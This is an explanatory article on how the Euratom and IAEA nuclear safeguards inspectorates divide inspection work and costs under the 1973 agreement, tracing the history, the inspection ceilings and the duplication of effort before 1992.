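# Cost-sharing between the Euratom and IAEA nuclear inspectorates

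## Why two inspectorates visit the same nuclear plants

Two bodies inspect civil nuclear plants in the European Union. The European Commission sends inspectors from its Euratom inspectorate under the safeguards chapter of the 1957 treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, sends inspectors mainly to verify that states without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to make them. The two groups often check the same fuel in the same building. A 1973 agreement governs how they work together but has no formula for splitting shared costs. Each body pays for the tasks it performs, so the way they divide the work largely determines how much each one pays.

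Euratom and the IAEA both apply safeguards, which are the accounting, measurement, surveillance and inspection used to check whether anyone has diverted civil nuclear material to other uses. Safeguards do not prevent accidents. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023) distinguishes them from nuclear safety and radiation protection, which protect people from ionising radiation.

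### What inspectors do at a plant

Safeguards start from the operator's accounts of its nuclear material. The current Euratom rulebook, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), treats a plant as one or more "material balance areas", zones in which the operator can measure whatever enters or leaves and take stock of what is there. Suppose a fuel plant held 1,000 kg of uranium at its last stocktaking and has since received 200 kg and shipped 150 kg. Its book inventory is 1,050 kg. If the operator measures 1,049 kg on hand, the 1 kg difference is "material unaccounted for".

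A missing kilogram does not necessarily mean theft, because no scale or laboratory analysis is exact. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) describes the usual test. Analysts estimate the standard deviation of the discrepancy from the known measurement errors, and treat the discrepancy as statistically significant only if it is more than two or three standard deviations from zero.

On a routine visit, inspectors compare the operator's reports with the underlying records, then count the items of material and check their identities. They use a radiation detector to check whether a container emits the radiation it should. To determine the quantity of material, they weigh the item and have a sample analysed. They also seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. An intact seal at the next visit is evidence that nobody has opened the container since, so the inspectors may not need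 to measure its contents again.

Inspectors can also reduce their work by measuring only a sample of the items. For a group of N similar items, the IAEA glossary gives the basic sample size as n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up. β is the inspectorate's accepted risk of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of items a diverter would have to empty to obtain the amount that matters. If that amount is 8 kg of plutonium, and a hypothetical store has 100 containers holding 2 kg each, the diverter must empty four, so D is 4. Inspectors would need to measure 44 containers for a 90% chance of including at least one of the four, or 16 for a 50% chance. If each container held 8 kg, the diverter would need to empty only one, and inspectors would need to measure 90 for a 90% chance of including it.

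So assurance takes working time, and the time needed rises steeply where a few items hold enough material for a weapon. The same arithmetic shows what two inspectorates could save. If both measure the same 44 containers, the repeat does not raise the chance that the sample includes an emptied one. It does protect against a mistake or a false report by whoever measured first, and it lets the second body vouch for the result itself.

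Both inspectorates count their effort in person-days of inspection (man-days in older texts). A person-day is one inspector with access to a facility on one day for up to eight hours, so two inspectors who spend three days at a plant use six. Much of the inspection schedule depends on the physical inventory verification, a usually yearly inspection that checks all material on hand against the operator's accounts. Under the 2025 regulation, an operator must take a physical inventory every calendar year, no more than 14 months after the last, and must send the Commission its programme for the work at least 40 days ahead. Any body that wants to verify the whole stock has reason to be there on those days, which is one reason the two inspectorates are so often at a plant at the same time. Shorter interim inspections take place between inventory verifications so that a diversion in February, for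 example, is not discovered only in December.

### Why Euratom had inspectors first

Euratom's control system is older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its founders wanted it for commercial reasons as much as for security. Western Europe was short of energy in the 1950s. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, recounts in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the United States was the largest supplier of nuclear material and sold it on condition that buyers used it only for civilian purposes and kept it traceable. Buyers therefore needed controls that Washington would trust. In *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, Ozga (2001) attributes much of the system's design to this need. The founders borrowed from American domestic law, from the safeguards in bilateral American agreements, and from the Baruch Plan, the failed American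 proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. They took the idea of inspection at any time and in any place from the Baruch Plan to convince the United States that they were strict.

They also wanted reassurance about one another. Parts of the French government feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, and in January 1956 the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, renounced a French bomb in favour of a common, wholly peaceful programme. But France then insisted on keeping its own weapons option. According to Ozga, it held that Euratom safeguards were right for its partners on security grounds but should not apply to France. Its partners, above all the Dutch, objected to this unequal treatment. The resulting treaty covers civil material in every member state, including France, but exempts material that a state has set aside for defence.

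Ownership gave the Community a further stake in nuclear material. Jean Monnet, the French diplomat who campaigned for the project, had proposed that Euratom own all fissile material, but the West Germans offered it "custody" instead. Under the final text, the Community owns special fissile material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, while operators have an unlimited right to possess and use it. This ownership is nominal in daily business, but the Court of Justice ruled in 1978 that because the material is the Community's property, any loss or misuse of it is the Community's concern.

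The Euratom Treaty took effect on 1 January 1958. Regulations of 1959 and 1960 required operators to declare the technical characteristics of their plants, keep accounts of their nuclear material and open their operating records on demand.

### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty brought in the IAEA

The IAEA also dates from 1957, but its statute gave it no general right to inspect. It could apply safeguards only to projects it had assisted or where states asked for them. Relations with Euratom started badly. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's Director General, thought that American support for a separate European system undermined the idea that his agency would one day control all fissile material. According to Ozga, he remarked that the United States sorted countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it trusted not at all. Euratom's members also resisted cooperating with the IAEA,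 even though the United States had provided for it in its own agreement with Euratom.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Article III obliges every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and to conclude an agreement with the IAEA for that purpose. It does not exempt states that already had other inspectors, but it lets states conclude the agreement alone or together with others. Mildenstein credits that option to the Community's members, who wanted to preserve their existing system. In 1973, Euratom and its non-nuclear-weapon members used the option to sign a joint agreement with the IAEA. The agreement entered into force in 1977 and now covers every EU member state except France, which has a separate one.

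The double system was therefore partly a choice. European governments could have let IAEA inspectors replace Euratom's in the states that had renounced nuclear weapons, but they went to some trouble to keep Euratom's.

### Two mandates in one building

The Commission and the IAEA inspect the same nuclear material for different purposes. Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty requires the Commission to satisfy itself that material is not diverted from the uses its users have declared, and that the Community meets its commitments to foreign suppliers. The IAEA has to establish that material has not gone into a nuclear weapon or other explosive device. In a country without nuclear weapons, one careful count can serve both purposes, so the physical work overlaps far more than the legal duties do.

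The 2025 Euratom regulation directly binds the companies that operate nuclear plants, without the need for national legislation. The Commission adds detailed rules for each larger plant through a decision addressed to its operator. It must consult the operator closely beforehand but makes the final decision itself, whereas the IAEA has to negotiate its equivalent document. Each operator reports its stock changes to the Commission every month. The Commission must reimburse operators at cost for special services that inspections require, provided that the Commission and the operator have signed an agreement beforehand.

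This rulebook has applied since 6 July 2025, although some of its new reporting forms become compulsory only in October 2028. The European Commission (2025) explains the change by citing a 2022 evaluation, which found that the 2005 rules were sound but were gradually becoming less effective as technology advanced. The new rules require less of holders of small quantities, but anyone planning a larger installation must now send a preliminary declaration as soon as the main design options are clear, so that the designers can allow for safeguards from the start. The Commission may still pass the data it collects to the IAEA.

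Euratom inspectors may at any time enter any place, see any data and question anyone who deals with nuclear material, as far as their task requires. If an operator refuses, the Commission applies to the President of the Court of Justice, who must rule within three days. For breaches, the Commission can issue a warning, withdraw special benefits, place the plant under outside administration or take the material away. Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency records nine such decisions between 1990 and 2021. Eight were warnings, and the other placed ANF, a German fuel company, under administration in 1990.

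IAEA safeguards rest on agreements with states. The Community and the states must consent to each inspector the IAEA designates, and on routine visits those inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in a plant. If something is wrong, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's governing body, which can call on the state or the Community to act. The Board can also report the matter to all member states and to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. No court has jurisdiction over disputes about these agreements, which provide for arbitration that nobody has ever used.

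Mildenstein judges the IAEA's system less effective on this point. She is a lawyer for the Commission, though, and its record consists almost entirely of warnings, which suggests that its stronger powers have mostly gone unused. One case does support her. IAEA inspectors in an EU member state found nuclear material that was missing from the accounts. The operator had earlier reported it as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, but it was poorly stored on the site. The IAEA took no enforcement measures against the state, while the Commission issued a formal warning in 2021 based on the IAEA's findings.

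The same case shows a limit of Euratom's inspections. The IAEA's inspectors found the material through the wider access they have had since 2004 under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear activity. Euratom inspectors mainly check whether declarations are true, and do not routinely use measures such as environmental sampling that might reveal undeclared material or activity. But Euratom safeguards begin with uranium ore, earlier in the fuel cycle than the IAEA's, and cover all civil material in France, where the IAEA inspects only certain civil installations.

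### Why neither could withdraw

If the Commission had stopped inspecting after 1977 and relied on the IAEA, it would have breached Article 77 of Euratom's founding treaty, which it has no power to waive. The member states could not have taken over the inspections, because safeguards are an exclusive competence of the Community. Commercial interests were also at stake, because Euratom has agreements with nine outside countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia. Many of these agreements require it to track particular batches of material according to the commitments attached to them, which the IAEA's mandate does not require the agency to do. French civil plants would also have lost most of their outside inspection, ending the equality that the other members had insisted on in the 1950s.

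The IAEA was no freer to leave. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty names it as the verifier, and the 1973 agreement gives it both the right and the obligation to apply safeguards. It also answered to governments outside Europe. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* gives an idea of how many countries are now under the same regime. If the IAEA had accepted Euratom's findings on trust, a group of rich states with large nuclear industries would in effect have certified themselves, and the degrees of trust that Cole complained about would have become official policy. Other regions could reasonably have asked for the same treatment.

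Each inspectorate therefore had to reach its own defensible finding about largely the same material, in plants whose operators were reluctant to stop work for two sets of inspectors. Their separate duties don't determine who must handle the detector or pay for the day spent reading it, which leaves open how the two can avoid paying twice for the same check.

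## What the 1973 agreement says about work and costs

The 1973 agreement handles cost-sharing mainly by dividing up tasks. Its only article on money, Article 15, is three sentences long in the Centre for International Law's *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973), an unofficial copy of the treaty text. The IAEA, Euratom and the member states each pay for carrying out their own responsibilities. The IAEA reimburses Euratom, a state or a company for extraordinary expenses caused by a specific IAEA request, provided that it agreed to do so in advance. In any case, the IAEA pays for additional measuring or sampling that its inspectors request.

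Article 15 sets no percentages for sharing costs and gives neither inspectorate a way to bill the other for ordinary work. Suppose checking the stock at a fuel plant takes Euratom's inspectors ten person-days. The Commission pays for all ten, even if the IAEA later relies on the results. If one IAEA inspector attends for four days, the IAEA pays for those four person-days and the total is 14. If the IAEA instead repeats the whole job, the total is 20. An operator who loses working time during the visit can claim from the IAEA only if the expense was extraordinary, it resulted from a specific IAEA request, and the IAEA promised beforehand to pay.

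Who pays therefore depends on whose job each task is. Most of the answer is in the Protocol, an annex on cooperation that forms part of the agreement. Applying Article 15 to its main provisions gives this division:

| Task | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting operators' reports, keeping central accounts and sending the IAEA monthly stock changes | Euratom | Euratom |
| Examining information about a plant's design | Both together | Each for its own staff |
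| Scheduling inspections | Euratom, in cooperation with the IAEA | Each for its own staff |
| Carrying out Euratom's inspections | Euratom | Euratom |
| Attending some of those inspections | IAEA | IAEA |
| Extra measuring or sampling at the request of IAEA inspectors | IAEA, Euratom or the operator | IAEA |

Outside Euratom, national governments do the accounting in the first row, because the IAEA's system requires a state to account for its own nuclear material. The Belgian government submitted the agreement to parliament in the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi portant approbation des actes internationaux suivants* (1973), and cited as an advantage that no member state would have to set up a national control system. Euratom's spending thus replaced some national spending as well as some of the IAEA's.

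### How far the IAEA may rely on Euratom

The division of tasks leaves open how many of Euratom's inspections the IAEA should attend or repeat. Article 3 requires the IAEA to verify the findings of Euratom's system, including through independent measurements and observations, and to take due account of how effective Euratom's safeguards are. Article 4 obliges all the parties to avoid unnecessary duplication, and Article 31 obliges the IAEA to make full use of Euratom's system. But the agreement does not define "unnecessary", so an IAEA official can cite Article 3 to justify a second measurement that a Commission official considers wasteful under Articles 4 and 31.

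The wording is a compromise between governments that wanted the IAEA to do very different amounts of work. When Belgium, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they declared that they would ratify it only after the IAEA and Euratom had reached an agreement. *Die internationale Kontrolle der europäischen Atomindustrie* (1973), an article in a German law journal, explains that ratifying without one would have put them under two control systems of roughly equal intensity and expense.

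An IAEA committee had meanwhile negotiated a model agreement for all parties without nuclear weapons. In *Safeguards*, Ungerer, West Germany's representative in Vienna, argued that it would lower the IAEA's costs, because a national accounting system would stand between the IAEA and the operators, and the IAEA would only have to verify that system's findings. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing alongside Ungerer, also wanted the IAEA to rely heavily on national findings, and insisted on complete equality of treatment. I. P. Morokhov, the Soviet governor at the IAEA, favoured combining national systems with independent checks. He also praised the committee's formula for funding the IAEA's side, which spread safeguards spending among its members through the regular budget. Governments far from Europe would therefore help pay for any duplication there.

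Talks between the IAEA and Euratom began in November 1971. According to the CIA bulletin *IAEA-EURATOM* (February 1972), Euratom held that IAEA staff need only verify its records routinely, without inspecting the plants themselves. The IAEA's staff had recently made proposals that essentially accepted this. West German industrialists were especially insistent on this limit, because they thought more rigorous IAEA inspections could put them at a disadvantage against competitors in countries such as France. Japan had made its own ratification conditional on safeguards no more onerous than Euratom's. The CIA also expected the Soviet Union to be wary of giving Euratom too privileged a position.

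France was not joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty but could hold up a Community decision. It wanted its partners to recognise it as a nuclear-weapon power with the same privileges as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Belgian memorandum describes the compromise in the Council's September 1971 negotiating mandate. Once the agreement with the IAEA took effect, Euratom's controls in France would apply only to material and plants controlled under an international agreement or a French undertaking. That is narrower than Euratom's present coverage of all French civil material. In return, any member state could ask the Council to examine whether another was gaining an industrial or economic advantage from its position on controls.

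The IAEA had much to gain from a deal. *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, by the IAEA official Fischer, reports the Director General as saying that it would bring more than half of the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons under the treaty's safeguards. The negotiators finished in July 1972, after seven rounds. In August, the CIA's second bulletin, also titled *IAEA-EURATOM* (1972), reported that a compromise limiting the role of IAEA inspectors had ended the long debate.

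The treaty text only partly supports this. The Europeans obtained limits on inspection and a preference for observing rather than measuring. But Article 74 allows the IAEA to make independent measurements of all nuclear material under the agreement, so the idea of checking only records was not adopted as a general rule.

American experience suggests that this right was worth keeping. Ozga recounts that from 1958 the United States had an agreement with Euratom that provided for checks on how well Euratom's safeguards worked. In practice, Euratom let American officials validate its techniques but refused them access to its records and inspection reports, as well as visits to compare the material on hand with the accounts. By 1967, the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not evaluate the effectiveness of Euratom's safeguards. An IAEA with access only to Euratom's paperwork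 would have seen more than the Americans did, but it still could not have told whether the paperwork was true.

The parties signed the agreement on 5 April 1973. Euratom had to amend its regulations before the agreement could take effect, and the new regulation came into force only in January 1977, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)519* (1977).

### The ceilings on IAEA inspection

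Articles 79 and 80 limit the routine inspection that the IAEA may carry out at each plant, and so limit what it may have to spend there. The limits depend on the amount and kind of material, which the agreement measures in effective kilograms. This unit gives more weight to material that is closer to use in a weapon:

- For plutonium, it is the weight in kilograms.
- For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction.
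- For uranium between 0.5% and 1%, which includes natural uranium, it is the weight multiplied by 0.0001.
- For uranium at or below 0.5%, and for thorium, it is the weight multiplied by 0.00005.

One effective kilogram is therefore 1 kg of plutonium, 625 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. In the formulas below, E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater. A year of inspection under the agreement is 300 person-days.

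| Type of facility | Yearly ceiling on routine IAEA inspection |
|---|---|
| Any with up to 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | One sixth of a year: 50 person-days |
| Other plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, with a minimum ceiling of 450 |
| All other plants | One third of a year plus 0.4 × E: 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

A plant might make ordinary reactor fuel from 500 tonnes of uranium a year, all enriched to 4%, and hold less than that in stock. Its throughput would be 500,000 × 0.04² = 800 effective kilograms. Because the plant has no plutonium and no uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling would be 100 + 0.4 × 800 = 420 person-days. The IAEA could then keep one inspector there for 300 days and a second for 120.

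A plant that processes 800 kg of plutonium a year also has 800 effective kilograms, but its ceiling is 30 × √800, or about 849 person-days. The difference reflects Article 7, which calls for concentrating inspection on stages of the fuel cycle with material that could readily be made into weapons. Because the formula uses a square root, larger plutonium plants have a lower ceiling per kilogram. Four times as much plutonium only doubles the ceiling, once the plant is large enough for the formula to exceed the minimum.

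These formulas give little indication of how much inspection a plant needs. Under Article 78, the IAEA must keep routine inspection to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. Article 81 lists what should determine the actual amount, including the form of the material, the effectiveness of Euratom's safeguards, the fuel cycle in the states concerned, their links with other countries, and new techniques. One test of effectiveness is how independent plant operators are of the safeguards system that checks them. Fischer thought this especially important for Euratom, because it required the IAEA to take account of Euratom's ability to verify operators' accounts impartially. Article 82 entitles Euratom to consultations if it considers that the IAEA is concentrating too much effort on particular plants.

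The ceilings do not apply to special inspections, which the IAEA may make if the information from Euratom and from routine visits is inadequate. They also do not limit what Euratom spends on inspections under its own treaty. Some negotiators of the model agreement had doubts about the basic design. Imai, for example, wondered whether its paragraphs on inspection frequency would have been different if the committee had had more time.

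### Why the agreed effort depends on Euratom

Below the ceilings, the two inspectorates agree on estimates of how many person-days each will spend at a plant. They calculate them using common "rules and methods" and record them in the facility attachment, a confidential document that also sets out which inspections each body will make. Article 11 of the Protocol requires them to take Euratom's inspections into account when they decide how much inspection the IAEA will do.

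Protocol Article 13 turns the estimates into actual maximums under normal operating conditions, but attaches five conditions:

1. The information about Euratom's safeguards remains valid.
2. So does the information that Euratom has provided about the plants.
3. Euratom keeps sending its accounting reports.
4. The two bodies keep coordinating their inspections.
5. Euratom keeps applying its own agreed inspection effort at the plant.

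The fifth condition links the two inspectorates' budgets. If the Commission halved its inspections at a plant to save money, the agreed maximum for the IAEA would no longer apply, and the IAEA could seek more person-days, up to the ceiling in Article 80. Governments that wanted less IAEA inspection therefore had to keep paying for Euratom inspections.

The strength of this incentive depends on the gap between the agreed maximum and the ceiling. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements" Supplementing the Agreement* (1979), which concerns a parallel agreement for Britain, gives some typical figures. The Commission wrote that the British rules were worded differently but would lead to the same practical results as those for the other member states. The table compares the draft's examples with the ceilings that the 1973 formulas would give. Mixed-oxide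 fuel contains plutonium as well as uranium, and a reprocessing plant chemically separates the components of spent fuel.

| Example | Euratom, person-days a year | IAEA, person-days a year | IAEA ceiling under the 1973 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite-moderated power reactor | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Fast breeder reactor with 1,000 kg of plutonium | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Mixed-oxide fuel plant using 300 kg of plutonium a year | 530 | 500 | 520 |
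| Reprocessing plant handling 1,000 kg of plutonium a year | 670 | 630 | 949 |

At the two reactors and the mixed-oxide plant, the IAEA's agreed effort was already close to the ceiling, so a cut by Euratom would have led to few extra IAEA inspections for the operator. At the reprocessing plant, the IAEA could have sought another 319 person-days. The estimates were also less exact than they look. For the mixed-oxide plant, each side's total includes 100 person-days for inspections at additional points, which the Commission acknowledges in its text are not based on calculations or the plant's characteristics.

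### Watching, sampling and sharing papers

Under Protocol Article 14, the IAEA inspects at the same time as Euratom and attends some of Euratom's inspections. It must limit itself to observing Euratom's inspectors whenever that is enough to achieve its purposes. The two bodies specify foreseeable exceptions in advance. If an unforeseen problem arises during a visit, IAEA inspectors may do their own checks if they find this essential and urgent and cannot otherwise achieve the purpose of the inspection. Under Article 15, the IAEA pays for any additional measurements they request.

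Observation saves the IAEA some equipment and laboratory work but does not by itself save person-days, because a day spent watching counts the same as a day spent measuring. To save staff time, the IAEA has to attend fewer inspections or send fewer people. The number of observers it sent was later a major source of duplication.

Several provisions help the IAEA choose which inspections to attend. Before an inspection, Euratom tells the IAEA the number, types and contents of the items it expects to check, so that the IAEA can decide whether its sampling plan requires it to attend. The two agree beforehand on how to select items at random, and normally take their samples together from the same batches. Afterwards, Euratom sends the IAEA its working papers from inspections that IAEA staff attended and its reports on those they did not. Mildenstein's article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency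 concludes that the Protocol gives the IAEA a right to be present and observe, while Euratom keeps general control of routine inspections and their timing.

Fischer described the intended result as a "thin" layer of IAEA sampling on top of a "fatter" Euratom layer. In the earlier example of 100 plutonium containers, Euratom might measure 44, and the IAEA might repeat 16 of those measurements. On their own, the IAEA's 16 give only a 50% chance of including an emptied container. But if they match Euratom's results, the IAEA has some reason to trust Euratom's other 28 measurements and does not have to make those itself. Fischer said this reasoning requires that the IAEA be able to verify both the operator's measurements and Euratom's, and that the selection be purely random. If Euratom could predict which measurements the IAEA would repeat, agreement on those 16 would be weak evidence about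 the rest.

In the British examples, however, the IAEA planned almost as much inspection work as Euratom. At the mixed-oxide plant, Euratom planned 30 more person-days than the IAEA. It allowed 20 for clean-out operations, for which the IAEA allowed none, and 40 for the physical inventory, for which the IAEA allowed 30. Both inspectorates planned the same number of person-days for every other activity on the list, from receiving plutonium to examining records. By then, they had agreed to work as joint teams at such plants, which differed from the arrangement Fischer had described in 1973.

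### The committee that settles the details

Protocol Article 25 sets up a Liaison Committee of Euratom and IAEA representatives. It must meet at least once a year to review how coordination is working, including the agreed estimates of inspection effort. It also meets at a lower level to discuss individual plants, for example when a change in throughput calls for new estimates, and refers unsettled questions to the main meeting. If either body considers extra work on a physical inventory essential, the committee must discuss and agree to it before anyone carries it out. According to Mildenstein, technical working groups now support the lower-level meetings.

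If the IAEA believes that Euratom is no longer meeting the conditions in Protocol Article 13, the committee must meet as soon as possible. The committee can propose new estimates but cannot impose them. A party that is still dissatisfied can take the question to the IAEA's Board of Governors or, for most disputes, to arbitration. Both are drastic steps in a disagreement over a few dozen person-days, so in practice either inspectorate can block a change in the division of work.

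The common rules and methods proved hard to change. Article 12 of the Protocol provides for reviewing them from time to time to take account of experience and new techniques. In 1979 the European Commission acknowledged that nobody had reviewed the rules since negotiators drew them up in 1971 and 1972, and that the inspectorates could no longer use them as they stood. It feared that updating them might jeopardise the delicate compromises that Euratom and the IAEA had since reached after long, difficult discussions. The Commission therefore negotiated an entirely new text for Britain and left the old rules in place for the other member states.

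## How inspections came to be duplicated before 1992

The 1973 agreement took effect in 1977. At plants with ordinary uranium fuel, IAEA inspectors then mostly watched Euratom's inspectors work, an arrangement that became known as the observation regime. At plants with more sensitive material, inspectors from both bodies worked as a joint team. By 1990 the IAEA was using about 3,000 person-days of inspection a year in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states.

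### The observation regime

The observation regime put the Protocol's preference for observation into practice. At the plant, Euratom's inspectors examined the accounts, weighed and measured the material, and recorded the results. The IAEA's inspectors watched them and took their own measurements only in exceptional cases.

In *Safeguards in the European Union* (1995), Thorstensen and Chitumbo give a plant making low-enriched uranium fuel as an example of this regime. Both were officials in the IAEA division they describe. Most power reactors probably came under the regime too, because the joint-team rules applied to a reactor only if it used significant amounts of plutonium or the two bodies agreed to include it.

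Observing an inspection could take as many people as carrying it out. Suppose Euratom sends three inspectors to a fuel plant for a four-day stocktaking, using 12 person-days. One weighs containers, one uses the radiation detector, and one goes through the records. A single IAEA observer adds four person-days but can watch only one of these jobs at a time. To watch all three throughout, the IAEA must send three people, which brings the total to 24 person-days. Repeating the entire inspection would take the same number, although with observers the operator avoids a second round of measurements.

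Plans from the period suggest that the IAEA expected to send about as many people as Euratom. The European Commission's 1979 draft for Britain includes six worked examples, and in each of them the IAEA's planned effort is at least 90% of Euratom's. One example is a graphite-moderated power reactor fuelled with natural or low-enriched uranium, which would not normally have needed a joint team. Each body planned to spend 30 person-days there checking fuel leaving the reactor, ten examining records and five taking measurements. Their plans differed only for the physical inventory, to which Euratom assigned five person-days and the IAEA three. The actual numbers may have differed from those planned.

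### Joint teams

The EU's member governments, meeting in the Council, approved the joint-team arrangements in September 1977. The 1979 draft applies them to enrichment plants, reprocessing plants, and installations using significant quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Euratom and the IAEA could agree to add other installations.

A joint team treated all the routine inspection at a plant as one task and had no leader from either body. Its members decided among themselves who would do what:

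1. They drew up a common sampling plan.
2. Any member could do a job that needed one person. If a job needed more than one, inspectors from both bodies took part.
3. They recorded basic data on a common set of working papers as far as possible, and checked together that the data were complete and correct.
4. Each organisation received identical copies of everything.
5. Requests to the operator normally went through the Euratom inspector. An IAEA inspector came along whenever the IAEA thought this necessary.

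On paper, this arrangement was economical, and it already allowed one inspector to do a job for both bodies. But the rules still allowed some duplication. Each organisation could have its own analysis done on the samples. If both needed a seal, the team was to apply a single agreed one, but until they had agreed on one, each could attach its own.

The planned working time was also nearly equal. In the draft's example of a reprocessing plant, the operator dissolves about 350 batches of spent fuel a year, and inspectors verify the measurement of each batch as it enters the process. The plan gives Euratom and the IAEA 350 person-days each for this work, plus 30 each for examining records and 90 each for preparing samples for shipment. The draft does not specify how many people each job needed. Sending one inspector from each body to check a batch was duplication only if one person could do it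 alone, in which case the plan set aside twice the time required.

### Inspections and samples around 1990

Some of the figures that Thorstensen and Chitumbo give for the IAEA's work under the two regimes are the IAEA's own totals, while others depend on their assumptions or judgement.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA effort at one mixed-oxide fuel plant, under a joint team | 650 person-days a year | Reported total, apparently rounded |
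| IAEA effort at a second mixed-oxide fuel plant, under a joint team | 400 person-days a year | Reported total, apparently rounded |
| IAEA effort at a low-enriched uranium fuel plant, under observation | 450 person-days a year | Reported total, apparently rounded |
| All IAEA inspection in the states concerned, 1990–91 | About 3,000 person-days a year | Reported total, rounded |
| Samples taken by the IAEA for analysis, 1990 | More than 300 | Count |
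| Samples taken by Euratom, 1990 | At least as many | Assumption |
| Samples taken by both | More than 600 | The IAEA's count plus the assumption |
| Samples needed | About half that total | Judgement |

At the first mixed-oxide plant, 650 person-days of IAEA inspection amounted to more than two inspectors on each of 300 days, in addition to Euratom's. The ceilings in the 1973 agreement did little to prevent this, since a plant processing only about 470 kg of plutonium a year has a ceiling of 650 person-days.

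Thorstensen and Chitumbo call the three fuel plants "extreme cases" and consider the inspection effort there much higher than necessary. Together the three took 1,500 person-days, about half of the IAEA's total. Fuel fabrication plants as a whole accounted for 60% of inspection effort under the agreement, although the article lists only seven of them among 129 facilities, not counting small locations.

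Some of this effort came from demanding inspection methods and would have been needed even with one inspectorate. At the first mixed-oxide plant, inspectors used a scheme called "follow-up and balancing of mixes", which Thorstensen and Chitumbo describe as labour-intensive. At another, inspectors were present continuously. The person-day totals therefore don't measure duplication alone.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo also do not report how much time Euratom spent. If the proportions in the 1979 plans still held, the two bodies together spent somewhat more than 6,000 person-days a year. This estimate is rough because the plans were a decade old and described British plants.

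The sample figures show how far practice had moved from the limited IAEA sampling that Fischer described in 1973. If Euratom had taken 300 samples and the IAEA had duplicated a quarter of them, the total would have been 375. Instead, on Thorstensen and Chitumbo's assumption, the two bodies took more than 600, and each sent its own to a separate laboratory. They judged that about half would have been enough, which implies that one set of roughly 300 could have served both bodies.

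### Two video systems

Euratom and the IAEA also duplicated work away from the plants. They were developing different video surveillance systems to record what happened between inspections. Thorstensen and Chitumbo report that the two organisations did most of their research and development separately and also duplicated resources in training.

Euratom and the IAEA had agreed to cooperate on these subjects years earlier. *Main features of the Euratom-IAEA safeguards R and D cooperation programme* describes an exchange of letters in May 1981 that set out areas for joint work, including surveillance, measurement technology, data evaluation and training. The letters evidently did not lead to a common camera system. Each body paid to develop its own equipment and did not need the other's approval, so both could continue separately despite the agreement.

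### The joint review of 1991

In September 1991, the senior level of the Liaison Committee set up a working group to find ways for Euratom and the IAEA to cooperate more closely. The group delivered two reports in April 1992. It recommended ending both the observation regime and the joint teams, and starting talks on a partnership immediately.

Euratom later described the review's findings in stronger terms than the IAEA's officials did. It said the review had found a high level of duplication and inspection methods that used an unreasonable number of staff. It also said the inspection effort was vastly greater than at plants outside the Community and wasted the IAEA's resources. Euratom had an interest in this conclusion because it had wanted a smaller role for IAEA inspectors since the 1971 negotiations. But Thorstensen and Chitumbo, writing from the IAEA's side, agreed that there had been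 unnecessary duplication and too much inspection. They did not publish figures for comparable plants elsewhere, so it is hard to judge how much greater the effort was.

### Why the duplication lasted

Both bodies had to check the material because of their legal duties. The joint-team rules therefore entitled each organisation to all the information it needed to reach an independent conclusion.

The checking probably took so much time more because of how the IAEA gathered evidence than because of these legal duties. Under the observation regime, the IAEA relied heavily on what its own staff had seen, so sending fewer observers meant having less evidence. This is an inference from how the regime worked, but it fits the later fall in effort better than the duties alone do. The duties stayed in force after 1992, while the IAEA's effort fell by more than half, partly because two large plants had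 shut down.

Another possible cause is the IAEA's inspection criteria, which specify what inspectors must check at each type of plant and how often. According to *The role of regional systems in international non-proliferation safeguards*, a paper from the European Commission in Luxembourg, about 80% of the IAEA's safeguards spending in 1990 went to countries or regions with little or no probability of diversion. The paper links this to the political principle of non-discrimination, which made it hard for the IAEA to concentrate on the states that worried it most.

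That helps explain why Western Europe, with its many nuclear plants, took up so much of the IAEA's time, but not why a plant there received more inspection than a similar plant elsewhere. Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute much of the later saving to planning inspections to cover only what the criteria required. Inspectors had therefore been doing more than they needed to.

Distrust may also have contributed to the duplication, but the evidence for it is weaker and circumstantial. Ozga documents bad relations between Euratom and the IAEA in their early years, but that does not establish what inspectors thought of one another in the 1980s. The separate laboratory analyses and seals could be signs of distrust, but they could equally be the precautions of an agency that had to defend its findings to governments around the world. Thorstensen and Chitumbo praise Euratom's technical competence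 and its more than 30 years of experience, although they were writing when the IAEA was already relying on it more. Even if the IAEA trusted Euratom completely, it had a reason to be cautious, because Japan and others had insisted on equal treatment when the agreement was negotiated.

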